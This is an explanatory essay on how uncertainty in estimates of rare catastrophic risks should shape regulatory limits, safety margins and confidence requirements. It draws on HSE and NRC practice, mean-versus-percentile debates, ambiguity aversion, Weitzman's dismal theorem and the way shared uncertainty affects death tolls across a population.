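# How uncertainty in catastrophic-risk estimates should affect safety margins and required confidence

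## What risk estimates, limits and safety margins are

A risk estimate is a best judgement of how probable some harm is, and a limit is the highest probability, or the highest expected harm, that a decision-maker will accept. Regulators of chemical works, nuclear reactors and other hazardous activities routinely compare the two. The comparison is easy when accidents are common enough to count. But catastrophes are rare, and some have never happened, so analysts have to estimate their risk from models, sparse data and judgement. Such an estimate can be wrong by orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but the decision-maker must still decide whether to allow the activity.

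Suppose an analyst estimates that a chemical plant has a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster each year, but says the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. If the limit is one in 100,000 a year, the estimate is a tenth of the limit, but the highest figure in the analyst's range is equal to it.

These figures are close to ones in real use. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), advises planners against most sizeable housing developments near a chemical plant if a typical resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year. It raises no safety objection if the risk is below 1 in a million, and looks more closely at cases in between, according to its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

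### Probability, frequency and two kinds of uncertainty

"Risk" has several technical senses. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson counts five in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), including an unwanted event, its cause, and its probability. Professional risk analysts mostly mean the probability multiplied by a measure of the harm, which is also the "often-used" definition in an engineering textbook, TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*. Kaplan and Garrick objected in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981) that this product treats a rare disaster as equal to a frequent mishap. They preferred to describe a risk by stating what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be.

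Kaplan and Garrick also distinguished frequency from probability, two words that most people use interchangeably. A frequency is how often something happens over repeated trials, real or imagined, such as the number of disasters per million years of operating works like this one. A probability expresses a state of knowledge as a number. To define the scale, they imagined a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 means the degree of confidence you would have in drawing number 632 or lower, and you can use the same number for a one-off event, such as a horse race, if you are equally confident of the outcome. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists "frequency" and "probability" in its risk glossary as an example of terms that people sometimes use incorrectly.

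The analyst in the opening case needs both "probability" and "frequency". Disasters happen at works of this kind with some frequency, but nobody knows it exactly, so the analyst assigns probabilities to the values it might have. Kaplan and Garrick called this "probability of frequency".

Two kinds of uncertainty affect a risk estimate. Even someone who knew that the frequency was exactly one in a million a year could not say in which year the disaster would come. This is chance variation, or aleatory uncertainty, and learning more about the works does not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about the frequency itself. The range "ten times higher or ten times lower" describes this second kind, which better evidence can reduce.

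Nuclear regulators classify uncertainty from lack of knowledge in some detail because they rely on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which traces how equipment failures and human errors could combine into an accident. The main American text is the NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009, revised 2017). Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the right values of the inputs, such as how often a certain pump fails when there have been too few failures to provide much data. Model uncertainty means not knowing whether the model has the right structure. One of the NRC's examples is how the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps behave after cooling is lost, for which experts have no agreed model. The NRC classifies missing routes to harm separately, as "completeness uncertainty", but in the broader usage they belong to model uncertainty, since a model that lacks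 a route to harm has the wrong structure. The NRC also acknowledges that the line between parameter and model uncertainty is blurred, because changing an input can amount to slightly changing the model.

For uncertain inputs, the analyst gives each one a probability distribution and carries these through the calculation, so the result is also a distribution. If the model itself is in doubt, the analyst usually reruns the calculation under other assumptions to see how much the result changes. If the analyst knows that something is missing, a separate, deliberately pessimistic calculation may show that it hardly matters. Nobody can do that for an omission nobody has noticed, so for those the NRC relies on other protections, such as safety margins.

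Critics of an early American study of reactor accidents worried about accidents that its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick granted the point and proposed adding a category called "other" to the list of scenarios, then asking what probability to give it, since nothing in it had yet happened. If an analyst's factor of ten comes only from carrying uncertain inputs through one model, it leaves out the chance that the model is wrong. It also leaves out the wider possibility of argument failure, a serious flaw in the reasoning behind the estimate, which matters most when the limit is very low. Hansson remarks that for people who have to take the experts' word, the chance that the experts are mistaken may be the dominant part of the risk.

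### One uncertain risk, several numbers

When a risk is expressed as a distribution, "the estimate" is ambiguous. For example, an analyst might believe there is a 5% chance that the frequency is above 10 in a million per year and a 5% chance that it is below one in 10 million per year, with a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten). Three different figures could each summarise these beliefs.

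The median is one in a million, so the true frequency is as likely to be above that value as below it. The 95th percentile, which the true frequency has only a 5% chance of exceeding, is 10 in a million. The error factor is the 95th percentile divided by the median, here ten. The mean, which is the average of all the possible frequencies weighted by their probabilities, is about 2.7 in a million. It is higher than the median because the possible frequencies extend further above the median than below it. A frequency ten times the median is nine in a million above it, while a frequency one-tenth of the median is only 0.9 in a million below it.

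For a lognormal distribution the arithmetic is short. With EF for the error factor,

σ = ln(EF) / 1.645, and mean = median × exp(σ²/2).

With an error factor of ten, σ = 1.40 and the mean is 2.7 times the median. The mean is the figure to use for a single probability that the disaster happens next year. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2015) show in *Risk Analysis and Decision Theory* that taking this average, as Kaplan and Garrick had already done, is the same step decision theorists use to reduce several possible probability models to one prediction. Whether the mean or a high percentile should meet the limit is a separate, disputed question, though many of the NRC's guidelines use the mean.

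Some published risk figures are upper bounds rather than estimates in any of these senses. A risk bound is a value that the risk is argued not to exceed, and it does not show how far below that value the risk lies. A course text from the Open University warns that a "one-in-a-million" risk may be an upper bound, with the actual risk probably much lower and possibly zero. People also make the opposite mistake when they read a failure to find harm as an estimate of zero. Hansson's rule of thumb is that studies of human populations reliably detect an increase in a disease only if it is about 10% or more. Common fatal diseases such as lung cancer carry a lifetime risk of roughly one in ten, so even a very sensitive study could miss an extra lifetime risk of one in 100. If such a study finds no increase, it supports an upper bound of around one in 100 rather than an estimate of zero.

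### Limit, margin and confidence

People who say that uncertainty calls for more caution may want to tighten any of three things, and they often do not say which.

They may mean the limit itself. HSE's upper limits for an individual's risk of death are 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public on whom others impose a risk "in the wider interest of society". HSE expects operators to keep reducing the risk below these limits as far as is reasonably practicable, and regards a risk of around 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. To tighten the limit in the opening case, a regulator might replace 1 in 100,000 with 1 in a million.

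A safety margin is a deliberate gap between the limit and the estimated risk, or between the load a design can bear and the load it should meet. HSE applies the same logic to toxic substances at work. Toxicologists look for the highest exposure at which they have seen no harm, and HSE's advisers divide it by uncertainty factors that depend on the quality of the data, the severity of the effect and whether the evidence comes from animals. If no harm appeared at 50 milligrams per cubic metre and the combined factor were ten, the permitted exposure would be 5 milligrams per cubic metre. HSE publishes the result as an "exposure limit" that already includes the margin, which helps to explain why people mix up limits and margins. Anyone who adds another margin for the same gaps in the data counts those gaps twice.

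Confidence is the probability that the true risk is below a stated value, and doubt is one minus that probability. A regulator could keep the limit at one in 100,000, require no margin, and demand 95% confidence that the frequency is below the limit. The chemical works would just pass, because its 95th percentile equals the limit. If the regulator demanded 99% confidence, the works would fail, because the 99th percentile of the same distribution is about 26 in a million, above the limit of 10 in a million.

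A fixed tenfold margin, a 95% confidence rule and a lower limit can all look like "a factor of ten for safety", and in a single case they may even give the same verdict, but they respond differently to new evidence. Suppose new research cuts the error factor from ten to three. Under the fixed margin, the median estimate must still be no higher than one in a million. Under the 95% confidence rule, it may now rise to 3.3 in a million, because that rule is meant to protect against uncertainty and there is now less of it. If the limit is instead lowered to one in a million, the works in the opening case has only an even chance of meeting it, and research that narrows the range around the same median doesn't change that chance.

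"Confidence" has a second meaning that can mislead readers of safety arguments. Suppose facilities of one design have run for a combined 300,000 years without a disaster. If the true frequency were one in 100,000 a year or higher, the chance of such a record would have been at most about 5%. A classical statistician therefore reports that the frequency is below one in 100,000 a year, at a 95% confidence level. The 95% means that the method, over many uses, gives a true bound at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that this claim is true, which also depends on what one had reason to believe beforehand.

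The gap between the two can be large. Suppose the frequency can only be one in 100,000 or one in a million, and two people see the same clean record, with the same classical confidence level. The person who began by thinking the two frequencies equally likely now gives the higher one a probability of about 6%. The person who began 90% sure of the higher one still gives it a probability of about 38%.

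### Individual risk, societal risk and the F-N curve

Individual risk is the probability that a particular person comes to harm in a given period. Societal risk is the set of probabilities of accidents of different sizes across a population. A thousand people living beside a factory might each face a 1-in-100,000 risk of death a year because small accidents kill one of them about once a century, or because a single explosion, expected once in 100,000 years, would kill them all. Each person's risk and the average number of deaths a year, 0.01, are the same in both cases, but the societal risk is very different because only the explosion would kill a thousand people at once.

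Analysts display societal risk on an F-N curve, a graph of how often they expect accidents that kill N *or more* people. The words "or more" are what readers tend to miss. Kaplan and Garrick's method of drawing such a curve starts with the worst accident and adds the others in order of decreasing harm. Take an invented plant with only three kinds of accident:

| Deaths in the accident (N) | Frequency of that accident, per year | Frequency of N or more deaths, per year (F) |
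|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 | 99 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 900 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |

The first and last columns give the curve's three points. N is on the horizontal axis and F on the vertical, usually both in powers of ten, and the curve can only fall or stay level as N grows. The point at N = 10 includes the accidents that kill 100. Subtracting the next point from it gives back the frequency of accidents that kill exactly ten people, 99 in 100,000.

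The same graph can show a limit. HSE treats the risk from a single major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency of accidents that kill 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. It based this limit on the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risk ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements, and it cautions that the figure may not suit dam failures or crowd crushes. At the invented plant, the only accidents that kill 50 or more people are those that kill 100, and their frequency is 1 in 100,000 a year, one-twentieth of the limit.

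Curves on the same graph can come from either accident records or calculation. HSE's *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves* uses records of rail, road and air accidents from 1967 to 2001. In a chart of American hazards that accompanies *Societal fatality risk levels*, a Charles Sturt University teaching text, the curves for dam failures and air crashes also come from real events. The curve for nuclear plants is calculated, because no nuclear accident in the United States has killed a hundred people.

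A single curve doesn't show how uncertain the frequencies are, which matters especially when the curve is calculated. Kaplan and Garrick held that conveying a risk takes a family of curves, one for each set of frequencies that might be true. If the invented plant's curve is a median and the error factor is ten, the 95th-percentile curve at 50 deaths is 1 in 10,000 a year, which is still within HSE's criterion. With an error factor of 30, it is 3 in 10,000 a year, which exceeds the criterion.

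## Whether the average or a pessimistic estimate should meet the limit

Suppose the chemical works must meet a limit of 10 in a million a year, and the median estimate is still one in a million, but the error factor is 30 instead of 10. The mean is then about 8.5 in a million, just under the limit, while the 95th percentile is 30 in a million, three times the limit. Both figures summarise the same distribution, so calculation alone cannot settle whether the works should open. Someone has to decide which figure should meet the limit, and regulators have chosen differently in different fields.

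### The argument for the mean

In any one year the works either has a disaster or does not. For a single decision about it, the argument for the mean runs as follows:

1. The decision-maker can assign a probability to each value that the frequency of disasters might have.
2. If they knew the frequency, they would use it as their probability of a disaster. (For an event this rare, the yearly frequency and the probability for one year are practically the same number.)
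3. By the rules of probability, their overall probability of a disaster is the average of the possible frequencies, each weighted by how probable it is.
4. They care whether the disaster happens, and have no separate concern about how they arrived at its probability.

Two activities that could cause the same harm with the same mean probability are therefore equally risky, however much their spreads differ. The spread matters only because it affects the mean. At the works, it raises the mean to 8.5 in a million, although the median is one in a million. A regulator who calculated the mean and then added a margin for the spread would count the spread twice.

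*The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) illustrates the point with two chemicals. A year's exposure to chemical A carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of cancer. Chemical B is probably harmless, but there is a 5% chance that its risk is 1 in 1,000. Many people would choose A because B might be ten times worse. Yet the overall probability of getting cancer from B is 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is half the probability from A. Risk aversion doesn't justify choosing A, because both chemicals have the same possible outcomes, cancer or no cancer, and B makes cancer less likely. Risk aversion can justify buying fire insurance, because insurance adds a different outcome, a fire with compensation.

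The averaging in the third step is a theorem, so an opponent has to reject one of the other claims. Borgonovo and colleagues set out formal premises that are enough to justify averaging over the models. The main ones are the rules of consistent choice that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Under one of these, the sure-thing principle, if every option would bring the same outcome in some state of the world, your choice should not depend on what that outcome is. Borgonovo and colleagues add a condition about bets: if one event is at least as likely as another under every model you think possible, you should be at least as willing to bet on it.

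Baron (2017), in *Uncertainty and Probability within Utilitarian Theory*, defends the same conclusion on moral grounds. He argues that once an analyst has the best available judgement of a probability, which is the mean, the distribution around it should not change the decision. He allows two exceptions. One arises when the probability itself has consequences. Suppose the law forbids a bridge with more than a 2% chance of collapse in 100 years. If the bridge falls and investigators decide that the chance was really 3%, the builder is liable, so the builder has reason to care how likely the true figure is to exceed 2%. A company that has to satisfy a safety regulator is in much the same position, but the regulator is not, because its concern is whether the bridge will fall.

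Baron's other exception is for judgements that are probably biased in a known direction, for instance by wishful thinking. He recommends correcting the judgement, or following a simple rule if the distortion is very large. An estimate from a firm that wants permission to operate might need such a correction. After the correction, the argument for using the mean applies again.

### Ambiguity and unknown probabilities

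Many people care how they arrived at a probability. Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each blue or yellow, in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather win $100 if a ball drawn at random is red than if it is blue, because they know the chance of red is one in three. Most people would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow" for the same $100, and they know the chance of "blue or yellow" is two in three.

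No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring red to blue makes sense only if the chance of blue is below one in three, while preferring "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow" makes sense only if it is above one in three. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, because both bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow. Decision theorists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion.

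Baron regards ambiguity as a matter of perception and shows how easily the feeling can change. In his example, you guess the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn of 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. After the draw, a coin toss decides whether your guess or the opposite colour wins. Your chance of winning is now one half, though you know no more about the urn than before. However, this depends on being able to bet on either colour. A regulator cannot toss a coin to decide whether a dangerous plant or a safe one counts as a win, so the example does not show that ambiguity is harmless in regulation.

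Decision theorists have also built ambiguity aversion into formulas, which makes it possible to see what it would do to a limit. In one version that Borgonovo and colleagues present, the decision-maker compares the limit with an adjusted risk. For a harm that either happens or does not, their formula amounts to

adjusted risk = (1/λ) × ln(Σ wᵢ e^(λpᵢ)),

where the pᵢ are the possible probabilities of harm, the wᵢ are their weights and λ is the strength of the aversion. With λ close to zero the adjusted risk is the mean, and as λ grows it approaches the highest value that the decision-maker thinks possible. For chemical B it climbs from 1 in 20,000 towards 1 in 1,000, and passes 1 in 10,000 when λ is about 1,370. If the limit were 1 in 10,000, two regulators with identical evidence could disagree about chemical B merely because one had a λ of 1,000 and the other a λ of 2,000.

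Borgonovo and colleagues suggest that such aversion may be "normatively compelling" for catastrophic risks, and credit the idea to 1992 work on nuclear safety by Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck. A person whose λ is above 1,370, though, will choose chemical A and so double their own chance of cancer. They get a better-understood risk in exchange, but it is hard to say why that is worth having if they cannot use the knowledge to protect themselves.

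Hansson objects to an earlier step in the argument, the claim that people can assign a probability to every possible frequency. Decision theorists speak of "risk" when the probabilities are known and of "uncertainty" when they are not, or not precisely enough. By that standard, Hansson says, only idealised cases such as fair dice and coins are clearly decisions under risk. The Bayesian ideal is to turn all uncertainty into probabilities, but he thinks no human mind could manage the resulting system of interconnected probabilities, so people have to rely on cruder attitudes such as "this will not happen" or "this might happen".

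Baron answers that a probability only has to make sense as a degree of belief. If you are indifferent between betting on an election result and betting on drawing a red ball from an urn in which 70% of the balls are red, your probability for that result is 0.7, even if you could not have named the number. He adds that rules which avoid probabilities often amount to treating the probability as zero or one, and that this usually does worse than a rough estimate. This is a fair reply to someone who would ignore the numbers, but a weaker one to someone who has a rough range and doubts that any particular distribution within it deserves belief. Estimates for a catastrophe that has never happened usually leave people in the latter position.

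Hansson also doubts that anyone must go by averages when an event is unique or very rare. Over thousands of road accidents, fewer people will almost certainly die under the policy with the lower expected number of deaths. But if someone must choose just once between a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 50 people and a 1 in 10 chance of killing one, he sees no compelling reason to go by the expected deaths, which are 0.05 and 0.1. This objection applies when the harms differ in size. The harm from chemicals A and B is the same, but B is less likely to cause it, so B is the better choice even for one person on one occasion.

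### The case for a high percentile

Most people leave for the airport earlier than their best estimate of the journey time requires, because waiting ten minutes is a smaller loss than missing a flight. *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults* uses this example in discussing how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) should choose its assumptions when the science is unsettled. It is an appendix to a National Academies report, written by one committee member on behalf of those who favoured caution. Society spends too much on controlling a risk if regulators overestimate it, and people die unnecessarily if they underestimate it. The appendix argues that the public has consistently treated underestimation as the worse mistake.

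The choice of percentile can express how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. In *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989), the risk analyst Finkel pointed out that using the 95th percentile treats an underestimate as 19 times as bad as an overestimate. The ratio is exact if the harm from an error is proportional to its size. If a regulator has to act on one figure, it is worth raising that figure slightly as long as 19 times the probability that the true value is above it exceeds the probability that the true value is below it. The two are equal at the 95th percentile, where 5% of the probability lies above the figure and 95% below. If the two errors were equally bad, the same reasoning would lead to the median.

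Defenders of the mean can accept that one error is worse than the other and account for this in the limit rather than in the estimate. If approving an activity brings a benefit G and a disaster would do harm D, approval is worthwhile on average when the mean probability is below G/D. Someone who decides that the disaster is twice as bad should halve the limit. Nichols and Zeckhauser make this reply to people who want cautious estimates for cancer because it is a dreadful way to die. They say that a school authority that cared most about poor pupils would give more weight to those pupils' progress rather than exaggerate how well their reading programme worked.

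I find no gap in that reply where regulators are free to set the limit by weighing costs.

 Where a statute has already fixed the limit, though, a cautious percentile may be the only adjustment left to them.

Accountability is another reason people give for caution. Officials can expect blame for approving a harmful product, while the people who would have benefited from a rejected product seldom know it. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) argue in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* that a desire to avoid blame biases the US Food and Drug Administration toward putting too much emphasis on the harm its approvals might do. A better version of the argument relies on the law. Congress told the EPA to set some air pollution standards with "an ample margin of safety", and in 1987 a federal court held that the agency could consider the limitations of risk assessment when doing so. An agency with such instructions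 is accountable for the chance that its risk estimate is too low.

Nichols and Zeckhauser think cautious estimates make officials less accountable. They say scientists at the EPA usually gave the agency's political heads only a "plausible upper bound", without the most likely value or the range, and so decided how cautious to be, which was the political heads' job. Finkel answers that every summary figure, including the median and the mean, contains a value judgement. Both objections are to publishing a single number, so an agency could meet them by publishing the full distribution, whichever figure it then compared with the limit.

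A firm can also have more to gain from research when it must meet a limit on a percentile rather than on the mean. When studies cut the error factor at the works from ten to three around the same median, as in the earlier example, the 95th percentile falls from 10 to 3 in a million, but the mean falls only from 2.7 to 1.2 in a million. Moreover, nobody who believes their own distribution can expect research to lower the mean on average, because the small chance of a large rise offsets the likely small falls.

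The details of the rule can reverse this incentive. Finkel observes that if a regulator always uses the animal test that gives the highest risk, a company has no reason to pay for another test, since the result can only raise the figure or leave it unchanged. New science may also widen the range. In 1987 the EPA cut its estimate of the potency of methylene chloride, a solvent, by a factor of 8.8, after industry researchers modelled how mouse and human bodies process it. The model needed 46 biological measurements, and the EPA used a single best estimate for each. Two government scientists then ran the model 1,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges. The 95th percentile of their results was higher than the EPA's original estimate.

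### How pessimistic assumptions compound

Agencies have often tried to be cautious by choosing a pessimistic value for each input, without calculating a percentile of the final risk. Nichols and Zeckhauser show that if a risk is the product of five independent factors and the analyst doubles each one to be safe, the result is 32 times the expected risk. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, other analysts considered two alternative values for each of three factors, and their highest estimate was 35,000 times their lowest.

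Nichols and Zeckhauser's more serious complaint is that the exaggeration varies between hazards, so it can put them in the wrong order. Suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but analysts overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B will then look two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator who bans B may drive people to use A instead.

Something similar nearly happened with petrol. In 1985 the EPA decided to sharply tighten the limit on lead in petrol, with estimated benefits at least three times the costs. Critics had objected that cutting the lead was likely to increase benzene, which causes cancer. The EPA estimated the benzene risk by extrapolating from workers who had breathed concentrations more than 1,000 times higher than those in ordinary air, while its lead estimate included only effects that researchers had documented at or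 near everyday exposures. The rule survived partly because even the inflated benzene estimate, for emissions from service stations, was below four cancer cases a year.

Finkel accepts that uneven caution can misdirect resources, but thinks that critics exaggerate how much cautious inputs compound. If an analyst uses the 95th percentile for each of three equally uncertain lognormal inputs, the chance that the final estimate is too low is about 1 in 500. It would be 1 in 8,000 (0.05 cubed) by the reasoning of some critics, who assumed that the final estimate is too low only if every input is too low. But one very large underestimate can outweigh two overestimates.

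Finkel also argues that not all the usual assumptions are pessimistic. Researchers often assume that risk falls in proportion to dose, which most people considered cautious. For vinyl chloride, however, low-dose tests implied a potency nine times higher than high-dose tests did. Assessments also commonly ignored differences in susceptibility between people, and Finkel thought it plausible that one person in 20 was about 25 times as susceptible to carcinogens as the average person. Pessimism about some inputs may therefore make up for omissions elsewhere.

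That is a reasonable defence of the overall size of the EPA's estimates, but not of how they rank hazards, because nothing ensures that the pessimism is greatest where the omissions are worst. Calculating the percentile of the final risk removes the compounding, but it still treats familiar hazards more leniently. A hazard known to have a risk of exactly 2.7 in a million has the same mean as the works with an error factor of ten, but a 95th-percentile rule would make the works look almost four times as dangerous.

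### When the mean is higher than the 95th percentile

So far the percentile has been the stricter of the two figures. It is not always so. For a lognormal distribution, with σ the spread on a logarithmic scale as before,

mean / median = exp(σ²/2), and 95th percentile / median = exp(1.645σ).

The mean is the higher of the two when σ²/2 is greater than 1.645σ, which happens when σ is greater than 3.29. The error factor is then above exp(1.645 × 3.29), or about 224. With a median of one in a million, the figures are:

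| Error factor | Mean (per million) | 95th percentile (per million) | Share of the mean that comes from the top 5% of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 3 | 16% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 10 | 40% |
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 88% |
| 224 | 224 | 224 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 6,700 | 1,000 | 99% |

With an error factor of 1,000 and a limit of 1 in 1,000, the activity's 95th percentile would just meet the limit, but its mean would be more than six times the limit. A regulator who chose the percentile to be careful would have picked the laxer rule. Even at lower error factors, the percentile adds less caution than people might expect. The 95th percentile of a lognormal distribution is never more than about 3.9 times the mean, and it reaches that ratio at an error factor of around 15.

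Error factors above 200 are large, but assessments can produce them. According to the National Academies appendix, the mean and the 95th percentile become virtually identical when the standard error is a factor of 25 in either direction, which corresponds to an error factor of about 200. Finkel gives an example of a risk with three inputs, each with an error factor, as defined here, of about 44. Multiplying the inputs gives an overall error factor of about 700 and a mean four times the 95th percentile. If the highest and lowest estimates for perchloroethylene were the 95th and 5th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, its error factor would be about 187.

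As the last column of the table shows, at an error factor of 100, seven-eighths of the mean comes from the highest 5% of possible values, where the analyst usually has the least evidence. Two analysts who agree up to the 95th percentile can therefore calculate very different means if they assume different distributions above it. Averaging forecasts of AI catastrophe has the same problem. The 95th percentile is stable partly because it leaves out important information about how bad things might be above it.

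The lognormal distribution causes a further error if the uncertain quantity is a probability, because the distribution has no upper limit and a probability, unlike a frequency, cannot be above 1. With a median of one in a million and an error factor of 1,000, it gives a chance of about 1 in 2,000 to impossible values. Counting all of those as exactly 1 reduces the mean from 6,700 to about 1,700 in a million, which is still above the 95th percentile. At an error factor of 100, the correction is less than 1%. With this median, the correction raises the error factor at which the mean overtakes the 95th percentile from 224 to about 270.

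### Whether the mean exists

A probability capped at 1 always has a finite mean. But some limits apply to expected harm, and the size of a harm may have no obvious maximum, so the average can be infinite. The economist Martin Weitzman made this the basis of what he called the dismal theorem. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008), he argued that uncertainty about the structure of a problem makes extreme outcomes much more probable than they first appear, and that learning from data does not fully remove this effect.

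The theorem assumes that the spread of possible outcomes is unknown. Suppose that growth in consumption follows a bell curve around a known average. If the standard deviation were also known, the chance of a result five or more standard deviations below average would be about 1 in 3.5 million. But the standard deviation has to be estimated from a limited record, and the true one may be larger. Averaging over its possible values gives Student's t distribution, which has fat tails, meaning that extreme results are more likely than under a bell curve. With nine past observations and the usual starting assumptions, the chance of a result five or more estimated standard deviations below average is about 1 in 2,700. More observations make the tail thinner, but never as thin as a bell curve's.

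The expected loss is the sum of these chances multiplied by their losses. On a standard formula for welfare, each halving of consumption roughly doubles the loss, with no maximum as consumption approaches zero. Under a bell curve, each further halving becomes so much less likely than the one before that the expected loss stays finite. Under the fat-tailed curve from nine observations, a hundredth halving is only about 10% less likely than a ninety-ninth, but the loss is twice as great. Further halvings therefore add more and more to the sum, and the expected loss is infinite.

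In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) agreed that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of distributions, but replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not satisfy. In a later draft, Nordhaus (2010) wrote that these conditions concern the structure of the uncertainty and society's aversion to risk. The tail has to be fat enough, and the losses have to grow without limit and fast enough to outweigh their falling probabilities. If the worst possible loss is finite, the expected loss is finite however fat the tail is. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its particulars.

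An infinite expected loss would be useless for setting limits. It exceeds every limit, so a regulator would have to forbid the activity, along with any alternatives that also had fat tails. Capping the loss makes the expected loss finite, but the answer may then depend mostly on the cap. Suppose an activity's yearly chance of killing at least N people is 1 in 1,000 divided by the square root of N. If the analyst caps the loss at a million deaths, the expected toll is about two deaths a year. If the cap is the world's population, about eight billion, the expected toll is about 180 a year. Nearly all of that comes from accidents that kill more than a million people, whose combined chance is one in a million a year. An analyst cannot tell from records of smaller accidents which cap is right, and one who also counts the people who would otherwise have been born later would set it higher still.

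## Why shared uncertainty matters more for a population than for one person

In Nichols and Zeckhauser's choice between two chemicals, one person would either get cancer or not, so only the average probability mattered. A government that approves a chemical exposes millions of people to it, and if its scientists have underestimated the risk, they have underestimated it for everyone. This uncertainty is shared because it concerns one quantity that affects everyone exposed, so errors do not cancel across people.

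Suppose 10 million people eat food that contains a new additive. Toxicologists are 99% sure that each person's probability of dying from it is one in 10 million, but they think there is a 1% chance that it is one in 1,000. Each person's risk is then

0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁵,

or about one in 100,000, and the expected number of deaths is about 101. Yet a toll anywhere near 101 is almost impossible. If the additive is as safe as the toxicologists think, about one person will die. If it is not, about 10,000 will. Compare an older additive whose risk everyone knows to be exactly the average, 1.01 × 10⁻⁵. It will almost certainly kill between 70 and 130 people.

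Someone deciding whether to eat the food has no reason to prefer either additive, because the average risk is the same. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* argues that describing the uncertainty around a probability is often worth nothing to a decision-maker, and this is true for one person and one exposure. The uncertainty matters when more people are exposed. Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, found that the chance of a given number of events in n trials depends on the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ, where p is the uncertain probability. The chance that two particular people both die is the average of p². For the new additive, this is about one in 100 million, roughly 100 times the figure for the older one.

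### The variance of the death toll

The variance of the toll is its average squared distance from the mean. Let N be the number of people exposed, and assume that for any given p, one person's death does not affect another's.

1. If p were known, the toll would have a mean of Np and a variance of Np(1 − p), like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin.
2. When p is uncertain, the total variance is the average of Np(1 − p) over the possible values of p, plus the variance of the mean, Np.
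3. Multiplying a quantity by N multiplies its variance by N², so

Var(deaths) = N·E[p(1 − p)] + N²·Var(p),

where E stands for the average over the possible values of p.

Call N·E[p(1 − p)] the chance term and N²·Var(p) the shared term. For the new additive, the chance term is about 101 and the shared term about 990,000. The standard deviation, which is the square root of their sum, is about 995 deaths. For the older additive the shared term is zero and the standard deviation is about 10. (Even 995 is a poor description of a toll that will be either about one or about 10,000.)

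When N is 1, the two terms add up to E[p] × (1 − E[p]), the same variance as for a known risk equal to the average, so the uncertainty has no effect on one person's prospects. The terms are equal at about 1,000 people, and at 10 million the shared term is almost 10,000 times the chance term.

Luck averages out in a large population because one person's bad luck doesn't affect anyone else's. The standard deviation due to luck grows only with the square root of N, so it shrinks as a share of the toll. A mistake about p raises or lowers everyone's risk together, so its effect on the toll doubles when the population doubles. However many people eat the new additive, the standard deviation stays at roughly ten times the expected toll or more. Learning that the additive has killed your neighbour would raise your estimate of your own risk from about one in 100,000 to about one in 1,000, because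 you would now be 99% sure that the additive is dangerous. Howard calculated a similar jump for nuclear plants, where one plant's failure can significantly raise the probability that others in the same group will fail.

Life insurers have the same problem. Milevsky, Promislow and Young (2006), in *Killing the Law of Large Numbers*, showed that an insurer that knows the death rates can bring its risk per policy toward zero by selling more policies. If the rates are uncertain, some risk per policy remains however many policies it sells. According to *Pricing Life Insurance under Stochastic Mortality via the Instantaneous Sharpe Ratio* (2007), errors in estimated death rates affect a whole population together mainly because of medical breakthroughs and environmental changes.

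The formula assumes that deaths are independent for a given p. *Stochastic mortality models* (2019) uses a similar assumption for insurance and calls it relatively innocent, as long as one neglects large epidemics. Deaths are completely dependent when a hazard kills either all 10 million people or none of them. The probability of that single event is the mean of p, so the distribution of the toll is the same whether p is uncertain or known to equal that mean. The toll varies enormously, but only because the hazard is all-or-nothing. Shared uncertainty therefore greatly changes the distribution of the toll from an additive, a medicine or a fault in a popular car, but not from one explosion that would kill everybody.

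### Independent errors across many hazards

Now suppose that manufacturers sell many additives, each to a different group of people. Each additive has a 1% chance of being dangerous, independently of the others. The expected toll is still 101, but its spread depends on how many additives there are:

| Number of additives | People exposed to each | Standard deviation of total deaths |
|---|---|---|
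| 1 | 10 million | 995 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 14 |
| 10 million | 1 | 10 |

With 10,000 additives, about 100 will be dangerous, and each of those will kill about one person. The toxicologists are as uncertain about each additive as before, but their errors cancel. With a separate additive for each person, the result is the same as if each person were known to face the average risk. Biologists use this equivalence when they model extinction. In *Predicting the loss of phylogenetic diversity under non-stationary diversification models* (2013), drawing each species' survival probability independently from one distribution gives the same result as assigning every species the average.

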